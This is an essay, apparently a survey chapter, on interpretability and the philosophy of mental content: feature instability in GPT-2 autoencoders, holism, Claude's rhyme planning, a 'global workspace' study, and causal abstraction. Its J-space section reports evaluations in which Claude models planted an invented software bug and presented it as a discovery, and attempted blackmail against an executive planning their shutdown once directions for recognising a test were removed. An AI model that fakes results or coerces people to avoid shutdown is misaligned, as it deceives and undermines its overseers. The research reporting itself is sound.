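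In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, an early language model. Each had 16,384 features and was trained on the same data in the same order, so only the random starting values differed. The autoencoders kept the 64 strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty.

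Two features counted as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and unstable if it had one in at most 5%.

| | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all features | 52% | 10% |
| How often the average feature is active | 0.44% of tokens | 0.18% of tokens |
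| Explanations that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Explanations that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

The explanations came from an automatic labelling system. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, while stable ones included more general concepts. Removing some stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

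More training didn't solve the problem, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8% even with 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder made a bigger difference. An autoencoder with the kind of penalty described above had only 0.3% unstable features at a similar level of sparsity, but it captured 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%.

### Unstable features in recurring subspaces

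The unstable features aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from one autoencoder mostly lay in directions that the unstable features from another could also account for, although few of the individual features matched. This is possible because different sets of axes can describe the same subspace, which is a flat region inside a larger space. On a tabletop, for example, one person could describe positions using axes parallel to the edges, and another could use axes along the diagonals.

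To see whether this could explain the instability, they built artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. The first 80 pointed in many different directions, while the other 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the first 80 almost every time but matched the other 20 only about a quarter of the time, though they still tended to find the region containing those 20.

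The artificial case is much tidier than the real one. The plane took up two of 32 dimensions, but the unstable features in GPT-2 effectively occupied about 60% of the available dimensions (the stable ones occupied 80%). Finding a region that large twice is a bit less surprising. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the mechanism need not explain every unstable feature.

Only the autoencoders changed in this experiment, so it would be strange to say that GPT-2's activations had 96 different sets of contents. A better conclusion is that some features belong to a researcher's description of the network and not to the network itself. The vehicle for those features, if there is one, may be a whole subspace. The bridge feature could well be stable, since it is far more like a concept than a feature for punctuation is, but this study didn't examine Claude.

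A sensible-looking label isn't enough to settle the matter. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features were stable, but the automatic explanations could still score well. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice between neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis to test. (The same worry about unique descriptions applies to algorithms as well as to features.)

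### Fodor and Lepore against holism

If features aren't the parts of word meanings, words may get their meanings from each other. Language models seem to fit this idea. Word2vec, a small model from 2013, represented each word as a point in a space with about 300 dimensions, and words with similar meanings ended up close together. It learned these positions from text alone, by predicting which words occur near each other. Grindrod and two colleagues argued in earlier work that such models embody a form of holism about word meaning. Grindrod says this picture of meaning is built into language models but may or may not be true of human language.

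In a well-known objection to holism, Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore argued that if every relation counts toward a word's meaning, hardly any two people will mean the same thing by "bridge". A holist will want to reply that the meanings are similar enough, but according to Fodor and Lepore, holists have no respectable account of this similarity.

Distance in a space seems to provide a measure of similarity, but Fodor and Lepore ask which space to use. In a space learned from travel writing, "bridge" will be close to "ferry" and far from "crown", while in one learned from dentists' notes the reverse will be true. We can't tell from either space which has the right distances. Distances within one space also don't measure how similar a word in that space is to a word in the other.

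Grindrod and his colleagues reply that people who work with these models don't compare positions. They compare neighbours. Two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same nearest neighbours in both. Suppose these are the five nearest neighbours of "bridge" in three spaces:

| Space learned from | Nearest neighbours of "bridge" | Shared with travel writing |
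|---|---|---|
| Travel writing | tunnel, viaduct, river, ferry, tower | – |
| Newspapers | tunnel, viaduct, river, road, dam | 3 of 5 |
| Dentists' notes | crown, implant, denture, filling, tooth | 0 of 5 |

The comparison works even if one space has 300 dimensions and another has 10,000. It depends on the network of relations between words, and each space is only one way of recording that network.

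This gives holists a measure of similarity that applies across spaces. But it counts "tunnel" in one space and "tunnel" in another as the same neighbour because they have the same spelling. Fodor and Lepore could ask why the two words should mean the same thing. The holist can only point to the neighbours of "tunnel", which raises the same question about them. The measure also can't distinguish Claude from the twin that learned from identical text in a world with a different Golden Gate Bridge, since every word would have the same neighbours in both models. A holist who wants "Golden Gate Bridge" to have a different meaning in each model needs to appeal to something outside the space.

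### Features as neighbours of words

Features seem to explain a word's meaning without mentioning other words, which looks like a threat to this kind of holism. Grindrod responds by putting features on the same level as words. Templeton and colleagues found that features with related meanings also lie close together, so features can join the network as extra nodes with their own neighbours. The bridge feature would then be less like a component of the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and more like another expression with a similar meaning.

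Grindrod adds the condition that the features must be countable. Activation space is continuous, so between any two features there is another direction. If every such direction were also a feature, there would be infinitely many, and it would be hard to see how they could form a network of separate nodes. He thinks our intuitions about meaning count against treating every direction as a feature. The features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall were close together in Claude, but nobody expects to find a meaningful person-feature halfway between them. He therefore takes the space of meanings to be discrete, or at least partly so. He allows for exceptions such as "tall", whose threshold may vary continuously.

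This is convincing for people but less so for colours, since there is a meaningful shade between any red and any orange. The GPT-2 results also make the condition harder to meet. If autoencoders can divide up a subspace in many equally good ways, there may be no fact about which directions in it are the nodes. Features also have no spelling to identify them by, so a researcher comparing neighbours across two autoencoders first has to decide which features are the same, and this proved difficult for the unstable ones. Grindrod could restrict the network to stable features or treat a whole subspace as a single node. Either would keep the list of nodes finite, but the nodes would no longer be just whatever an autoencoder finds.

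### Why holism about words is a different claim

Holism about word meaning differs from the claim that a signal has content only if it has a functional role. Both make meaning depend on a larger pattern, but for Grindrod that pattern consists of similarities between words and features, while a functional role consists of the signal's causes and effects.

Suppose an engineer saves all of Claude's word vectors and feature directions to a disk and puts the disk in a drawer. Every item keeps its position relative to the others, so the relations Grindrod describes are still there. But nothing on the disk responds to bridges or affects what anyone writes. If vehicles need a functional role to have content, nothing on the disk is about a bridge until something uses it, except perhaps in the way a printed page can be about one.

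Dennett's coin detector is the opposite case. Its accepting state has a clear functional role but no interesting neighbours. If that state is about quarters, a state can have content without belonging to a web of related meanings. A researcher could therefore accept Grindrod's whole argument about words without knowing whether the bridge signal needs consumers to have content. She could also be certain that it does and still reject holism.

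### Contents that share the same cells

Superposition raises a further problem for the bridge signal, because the neurons that carry it also carry many other signals. If every content needed its own separate machinery, few features would have content. Burnston argues in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience* that contents don't need separate machinery. He writes about the brain, but the problem is much the same.

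Burnston's main example is a study in which monkeys watched moving, coloured dots. A cue told them whether to look left or right based on the direction in which most of the dots were moving or on the more common colour. Most of the cells recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, so there was no separate group of motion cells. But when the researchers treated the activity of all the cells as a point in a space, motion and colour moved the point in different ways. When the cue was for motion, colour still affected the cells, but only motion pushed their activity towards one of the two choices. When the cue was for colour, the pattern reversed.

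Burnston concludes that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if differences in those contents have distinct effects on its activity and those effects help it perform its task. The vehicles can use exactly the same cells. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Nicholas Shea, that different contents belong to different parts or stages of the system. He thinks it would be arbitrary to say whether motion and colour have two vehicles in the monkeys or one vehicle with two dimensions.

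On this account, superposition doesn't prevent the bridge signal from having content, even if it shares all its neurons with other signals. But Burnston's second condition requires the signal to contribute to a task, so his view doesn't support the idea that a direction has content by itself. In the monkeys, the relevant pattern is the activity of the whole population of neurons.

In his other example, some cells in monkeys seemed to represent the value of whatever the animal had chosen. Activity across the whole population built up faster when the options were more valuable, and once the researchers accounted for that speed, the chosen value explained nothing more about the cells' responses. A feature could be misnamed in the same way if it rises with its supposed subject only because of something else the network is doing.

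Burnston also limits his conclusion to states that closely track variations in the environment, such as the direction of moving dots. He leaves open whether the brain's activity has the precise contents that we express in sentences. "The Golden Gate Bridge" is a much more specific content than "mostly moving left". To justify attributing it to the feature on Burnston's terms, a researcher would have to show that, at the strengths the feature normally reaches, mentions of this bridge affect Claude differently from mentions of other bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. The researcher would also have to show that this difference helps Claude answer correctly.

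## Planned rhymes and reportable concepts in Claude

The best-known experiment on the Golden Gate Bridge feature amplified it far beyond its normal strength. Later work at Anthropic studied signals in more ordinary roles. Some belong to a small circuit that helps Claude find a rhyme. Others carry concepts that many parts of the model can use and that Claude could report if asked. The wider role might give these signals their content. Or they might have that content anyway, and the role might make them something more, such as plans or thoughts that Claude can put into words.

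### Tracing a circuit

To find circuits, researchers build a simplified copy of the model, called a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs in each layer. Transcoders are closely related to sparse autoencoders, but they reproduce the MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation. Their features therefore partly reflect what the network does next. Friedman and Duede explain that transcoders use far fewer active units than the MLPs they replace, which makes them easier to interpret.

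The researchers then draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt. Each node is an active feature, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another. For example, if a feature for words that rhyme with "grab it" has a strength of 4, and each unit adds 0.5 to a feature for "rabbit", the arrow between them has a weight of 2.

The graph describes the replacement model, which is not a perfect copy of the original. When Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025, the replacement's top prediction matched the original model's only about half the time. Researchers make the outputs match for the prompt they are studying by adding whatever the transcoders missed, but these corrections have no interpretation. So a graph is best treated as a hypothesis, which researchers can test by changing the same features in the original model.

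### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues used this method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the second line ended in "habit". When they put in a feature for "green", it ended in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

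These results show that the features affect the last word, but a plan should also affect the words that lead up to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives an example, using a different method and a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". It already had an internal signal for "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced this with a signal for "light", the line ended in "morning light". If the signal had affected only the final word, the line would have ended in "coming light". This single couplet shows that such planning can happen, but not how often it does.

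### Five marks of an intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether signals in language models could be intentions, like a poet's intention to use a rhyme they have chosen. He tests the signals against five marks of human intention, drawn mainly from Michael Bratman's work. He considers output features, which directly affect the probability of particular tokens, as the rhyme features do, and function vectors, which represent a task.

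To make a function vector, researchers give a model many prompts with examples of the same task, such as turning "hot" into "cold" and "tall" into "short". They average the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task, then sum the averages. Putting this vector into the model can make it perform the task. The table gives Williams's verdicts, as Friedman and Duede report them.

| Mark | What an intention does | Williams's verdict |
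|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Has the job of making the world match its content | Plausibly met in some models |
| Distant outcomes | Can concern events well in the future | Met for at least ten tokens ahead, and longer ranges seem possible |
| Abstraction | Can leave open how to achieve the outcome | Met |
| Commitment | Stays fairly stable, ends deliberation and fits with other intentions | Doubtful, because rejected alternatives still affect the output |
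| Planning | Works with other intentions as part of a larger plan | Partly met, because the signals constrain each other but don't fully rule each other out |

Williams concludes that if these signals are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours. Counting their outcomes as distant is generous, since ten tokens is about one line of verse and a person can intend to retire in thirty years. But the length of the gap may matter less than whether anything keeps the plan in place until it is time to act, which is what the mark of commitment is about.

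### Keeping another word in reserve

Friedman and Duede think Williams is too quick to doubt commitment. In their version of the example, Claude has settled on "hat" as its rhyme but writes a line that would also make sense with "cat". Williams treats the influence of "cat" as evidence that Claude hasn't committed to "hat". They reply that people often choose how to carry out a plan partly to keep a good alternative open. For example, someone who plans to take the train to a wedding might buy a refundable ticket because she could take a coach instead. The coach affects which ticket she buys, but she still intends to take the train.

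This reply shows that the alternative's influence doesn't rule out a commitment, but it doesn't show that Claude has one. Two rhymes could also affect a line because the model hasn't settled on either. The result with "rabbit" and "habit" fits both descriptions. If someone suppresses the leading word, the other word would take over whether it was a fallback to a settled plan or the next strongest candidate in a choice the model hadn't made yet.

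A better test would be to strengthen the "habit" feature gradually while Claude is partway through the line. If the features are just competing, the probability of ending with "habit" should rise steadily. If Claude has something like a commitment to "rabbit", small changes should make almost no difference until they are large enough to overturn it. Researchers could also check whether Claude keeps its planned rhyme when a slightly better one becomes available, since intentions normally persist in such cases.

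### What the circuit adds to "rabbit"

Neither side of this dispute denies that the feature has content. They disagree about whether a signal that already represents "rabbit" is also an intention, so commitment and planning seem to be a further status that the signal has because of the circuit. Directive function is different because it affects what would count as a mistake.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists could be identical. If both say "butter" but the man has bought margarine, the detective's list is wrong, whereas the shopper's mistake is in what he bought. Similarly, if Claude is reading a story and a "rabbit" feature is active when the animal is a hare, the feature is wrong. If the feature is active as part of a plan to end a line with "rabbit" and the line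 ends in "habit", the plan has failed, but no signal has misdescribed anything.

In this case, the circuit seems to supply part of the feature's content as well as any status it has as a plan. Even if a feature for "rabbit" would be about rabbits, or the word "rabbit", without this circuit, it couldn't by itself represent that the next line will end in "rabbit". That content depends on where the feature is active and how later parts of the model use it.

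### Finding what Claude could say

A rhyme feature needs only a few consumers. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signals with many consumers, an idea they took from global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. According to the theory, most brain processes work separately and unconsciously, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. A person can then report this information and reason with it. The researchers investigated whether Claude has something that works similarly, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

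The researchers started with signals that Claude could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model says at that point or later. If h is the activation at some layer and h_final is an activation at the last layer, they calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

over 1,000 texts and many positions in each. Leaving out a scaling step, the lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score,

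scores = W × J × h

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into predictions. The highest scores form a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. Each word also has its own direction in activation space.

The averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on one context. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that the idea of an enemy might make "France" more likely in a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, though the two have no general connection. Suppose a change raises the score for "France" by 3 in that text and by 0 in nine others. Its average effect is 0.3. A change that raises the score by 2 in all ten has an average effect of 2, so it is a much better candidate for a signal about France.

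Only about 25 of these word directions are active above chance at once. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variation.

### Five signs of a workspace

Because of how the lens works, it would be no surprise if the J-space affected what Claude says. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it also serves the other functions of a workspace. In many of their experiments, they swapped the amounts of two concepts in an activation. For example, if an activation has 5 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", the edited activation has 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest stays the same.

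- **Report.** Claude thought of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer" just before Claude named it. After a swap with "rugby", Claude said "Rugby".
- **Control.** Claude copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".
- **Reasoning.** Claude normally gives 8 as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. After a swap of "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Swaps like this produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.
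- **Flexible use.** A single swap of "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over a wider range of subjects, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength.
- **Selectivity.** Some tasks depended on the J-space, while others continued normally without it.

In the spider example, swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that Claude identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains a bit of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

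A spider signal outside the J-space might have had the same effect, so the researchers built representations of concepts without using the lens, split each into a J-space part and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part. They counted a swap as successful if the new word was among the model's top five predictions in the naming task, or if the new answer came first in the reasoning task.

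| What they swapped | Naming an item | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part contained 6–7% of the variation in the naming task and about 10–15% in the reasoning task, yet it produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the rest worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

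The model's structure provides further evidence. The J-space has little readable content in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it mostly shows the next word. In between, the MLPs amplify its directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space content from one token to another. Switching off the top 1% of these heads reduced the rate at which Claude reported a concept planted by the researchers from 54% to 9%.

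### Work that continues without the J-space

In the clearest test of selectivity, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" with "French" while it read the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | peseta | franc |
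| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether another language interrupts the passage | yes | yes |

The word "Spanish" showed up in the lens about equally often in all of these tasks. So finding a concept in the J-space isn't enough to show that the model is using it there.

Line lengths gave a different result. When Claude continued a text with lines of about 46 characters, it broke its own lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. When they swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, it answered 65. The same swap didn't change where Claude broke its lines.

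The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every token across a range of layers. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before, but the strongest version reduced its score on two-step questions almost to zero. Its performance on maths problems fell less if it could write down its working, perhaps because the intermediate results were then in the text.

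Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as automatic. They admit that it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks these will be, and suggest that one could define an automatic task as one that doesn't need the J-space. But that definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The theory makes a real prediction only if we can tell which tasks are automatic in some other way.

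A training experiment gives more direct support for a link between what Claude could say and what it does. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles when interrupted during tasks. They then tested it without interruptions in situations where an AI agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in the J-space, and removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score to 0.22. Removing them from the original model did not change its score.

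### A set, a stream or a workspace

Anthropic invited several outside researchers to respond, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they and their colleagues call the finding a landmark but list some differences from the brain. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, while information in a language model passes through the layers only once for each token. In people, a stimulus also usually enters the workspace completely or not at all, and the first draft of Anthropic's paper hadn't shown this for Claude.

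Gurnee and colleagues also blended the input signals for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the network, it was usually close to the activation for one country or the other. This resembles the sudden entry the theory predicts, but the full activation showed the same pattern, which was only somewhat sharper in the J-space.

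Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, in another of the invited commentaries, separate three claims. The weakest is that Claude has a set of representations that it can report and reason with, and they find the evidence for this strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form a single stream, in which the current contents affect what enters next and shared mechanisms carry those contents to the rest of the model. They think the evidence for this is suggestive but inconclusive. The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace of the kind the theory describes, which connects specialised modules.

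Their main worry is how the researchers found the J-space. The lens selects directions with large effects on future words, so it could collect many signals that have little else in common, much as a search for loud noises would find both thunder and drills. Perhaps some of the signals help with arithmetic and others with stories, each through its own circuit. The attention heads that carry J-space content are evidence against this, but the reported scores are averages, and each head might carry only a fragment of that content.

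Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, contributed an invited commentary that independently replicates some of the findings on a model whose weights are public. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. Astral Codex Ten infers from the small size of the J-space part that most of Claude's thinking about a concept is unconscious. That doesn't quite follow, because the size is a share of the variation in an activation rather than a share of the thinking, and the remainder may include a lot that no later part of the model uses.

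### Does availability give a signal its content?

The line lengths are the best evidence that a signal can have content without being widely available. Claude breaks its lines in the right place, so something inside it must track their length. If that signal is too low, the next line will be too long, so there is a standard by which the signal can be wrong. A signal for line length could meet Yetman's conditions for representation with a single consumer. The argument holds only if the signal isn't in a part of the workspace that the lens fails to detect.

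Gurnee and colleagues describe the J-space as re-encoding information in a verbal form. If so, when someone asks Claude for the length, Claude has two signals with much the same content. The new signal makes that content widely available, while the original signal's status doesn't change. Similarly, when someone reads a thermometer and writes the temperature on a noticeboard, the thermometer was already about the temperature before anyone looked at it, and the notice adds nothing to that.

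Two experiments suggest that these signals are about more than words. The lens identifies the direction for "France" by its tendency to make Claude say "France", but the swap with "China" also changed Claude's answers about capitals, languages and continents. In the other experiment, Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese. The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger", and when the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", Claude gave the Chinese word for "long". A signal that only prompted an English word wouldn't explain the Chinese answer.

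Having several consumers may make a signal's content more precise. If the only circuit that used the "France" signal were one that names capitals, the signal could just as well be about Paris. Adding a circuit that names the continent wouldn't rule out Paris, which is also in Europe, but adding one that gives the country's population would. If content depends on use, these extra consumers help to make the signal about France, whereas on an informational theory they only help researchers to find out that it is. The swaps can't decide between the theories, but they suggest that, on a use-based theory, a signal needs enough varied consumers to rule out alternative contents and doesn't need to be available to the whole model.

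### "Fake" without a subject

Much of a signal's content may be unclear to researchers even when many parts of the model can use the signal. The lens lists single tokens, so it can't easily show a concept that takes several words, and some of its lists make no sense. It also doesn't show how the concepts fit together. Chalmers raised the same problem about *kill* and *humans*, and it affects some of the most striking results in the paper.

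The word "fake" appeared in the lens in several situations. It appeared when Sonnet 4.5, in a test that gave it access to a company's email, learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It also appeared when Opus 4.5 read search results that a tester had made up, and when Opus 4.6 had failed to find a software bug and was about to insert one and present it as a discovery. The natural interpretations are that the scenario is fake, that the search results are fake, and that Claude's own bug will be fake. The lens shows only the word "fake" each time, and the researchers infer from the context what it refers to.

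In the email test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and similar words. The share of responses in which Claude said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and its blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had helped keep Claude from blackmail, though it still usually refused on ethical grounds. This is a reasonable reading, especially as Claude rarely mentioned the test after the change. But the intervention removed these directions whatever they were about, so it would also have removed any thought that the emails were forged or that a threat would be a bluff. To test the content "this scenario is fake", researchers would need to find what connects "fake" to the scenario and change only that connection. The paper does not establish whether the J-space contains such a connection.

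## How freely a network may be interpreted, and the standards proposed

The word "fake" fits several thoughts Claude might have had about the email test, and a whole network can likewise fit several interpretations. If a signal gets its content from its place in a larger pattern, researchers have to find the pattern before they can say what the signal is about. But someone with enough freedom in describing a network can find almost any pattern in it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* warns that looser rules for what counts as carrying out a computation may allow too many claims about what a system's states represent.

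### Testing an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers it as a common language for interpretability, which should help researchers avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a network's inner workings. The main idea is that the algorithm and the network should respond to changes in the same way:

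τ(Run(network with change i)) = Run(algorithm with change ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. Changing the network, running it and translating the result should give the same state as translating the change first and running the algorithm with it.

Suppose a network receives four binary digits and has to say whether the two pairs are alike, in the sense that either both pairs match or neither does. The answer for 0 0 1 1 is yes, and the answer for 1 0 1 1 is no. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The network, which simplifies one in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, has four hidden units:

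h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The network's output is |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|, where 0 means yes and 1 means no. A researcher suspects that h₁ and h₂ together represent whether the first pair matches, since both are 0 if it does and one is 1 if it doesn't.

She can test this with an interchange intervention. She runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces some of its activations with the values they take on another input, the source. She makes the matching replacement in the algorithm and compares its answer with the network's.

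| Units copied from the source | Base | Source | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 | no | no |
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 0 1 | yes | yes |
| h₁ only | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 | yes | no |

The last row shows that h₁ alone does not represent whether the first pair matches. The test also shows that h₁ and h₂ do not record the first digit. If they did, copying their values from 1 1 1 1 into 0 0 1 1 should make the first pair look like 1 0 and change the answer to no. But the answer stays yes, because both units are zero for both inputs.

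The 16 possible inputs give 256 combinations of base and source, and the researcher's original hypothesis passes for all of them. The share of combinations that pass is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

The researcher knew which units to try. But agreement under interventions doesn't by itself say where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, and in a large network a variable is usually spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that describes the activation in new coordinates. They swap some of the new coordinates and convert the result back:

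h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with some coordinates taken from φ(h_source))

Distributed alignment search learns φ by adjusting it until the edited network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. If φ is a rotation, each new coordinate is a direction in activation space, like the directions for "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be that simple.

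### Any algorithm in any network

The freedom to choose φ turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. The proof covers swaps that use values from real inputs, as in the table, and it needs five assumptions:

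- It is possible to list the inputs, even if the list never ends.
- No layer loses any information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models, although they admit that the ones about information and outputs fail in some settings. The result holds roughly because each activation corresponds to only one input, so φ can be a function that recovers the input, runs the algorithm on it, and stores the intermediate result in its own coordinate. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can pick an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm would give, so the mapping runs the algorithm and the network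 only has to produce the output.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, using sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other person's name. If a researcher copies this variable's value from a sentence where the giver is named first, the answer should change to "Kristi".

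With a complex enough φ, accuracy was 100% even for models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect accuracy from the start. Linear maps did so only once the model was fully trained.

The result for untrained models goes beyond the proof, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network with random weights does not keep track of who has the mango. A better explanation is that φ learned the task itself, using the network as a source of information about the sentence. Sutter and colleagues also trained φ on some names and tested it on others, and its accuracy was low. If φ had found a general record of who gave what to whom, it should have been accurate on new names too.

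Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers can find whatever they like if they allow every map, but if they restrict themselves to linear maps they will miss anything that the network encodes in another way. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the older debate about how complex a probe should be, which they say nobody settled, and recommend deciding case by case.

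Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy reduces the researcher's freedom of interpretation without assuming that networks encode everything linearly. If a certain kind of map does equally well on the untrained copy, its success on the trained network is no evidence about what training produced. If it does much better on the trained network, the difference needs an explanation, whether or not the map is linear. Li and colleagues used this control for their nonlinear Othello probes.

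### A false feature found with a linear map

Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes.

Suppose the model's own number signal is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the extra neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. With the extra neuron's value first, "The man next to the counter" produces (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" produces (3, −1). A linear map treats the diagonal direction, halfway between the two signals, as a single variable. Copying the woman's value along this diagonal into the man's activation adds 3 to both coordinates and gives (0, 2). The number signal is now positive,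 so the model writes "The man next to the counter are".

The swap read a difference in one signal and wrote it into another, so a researcher who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the model chooses its verbs by gender. *Parasite Features* calls this a parasite feature, because it combines a direction that sorts the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. The example is artificial, but Ravichander and colleagues had already shown that real networks contain information their tasks don't require. *Parasite Features* also reports finding such features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

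In the artificial example, changing the extra neuron alone would reveal the mistake, because the verb would stay the same. This test is harder to run in a real network, where few directions are completely inert and it isn't obvious how to divide a suspect direction into its parts. Still, a claim that a signal controls an output is much better supported if the signal also varies with the output when nobody intervenes.

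### Rival explanations of one small network

The results so far concern mappings that are false or trivial. A different worry is that many respectable explanations could fit one network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Here are two formulas for XOR:

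(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas give the same answer for every input, but they use different intermediate steps. The top formula checks whether both inputs are on, while the bottom one instead checks whether only A is on. So choosing between the formulas also means choosing what the network's internal states are about.

Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits that could compute XOR without the rest of the network, then for ways to read the neurons in those circuits as logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where the algorithms' variables would pass every interchange intervention.

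| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own | 85 |
| Consistent readings of those circuits | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Placements of the two algorithms that pass every interchange intervention | 159, including some for each algorithm |

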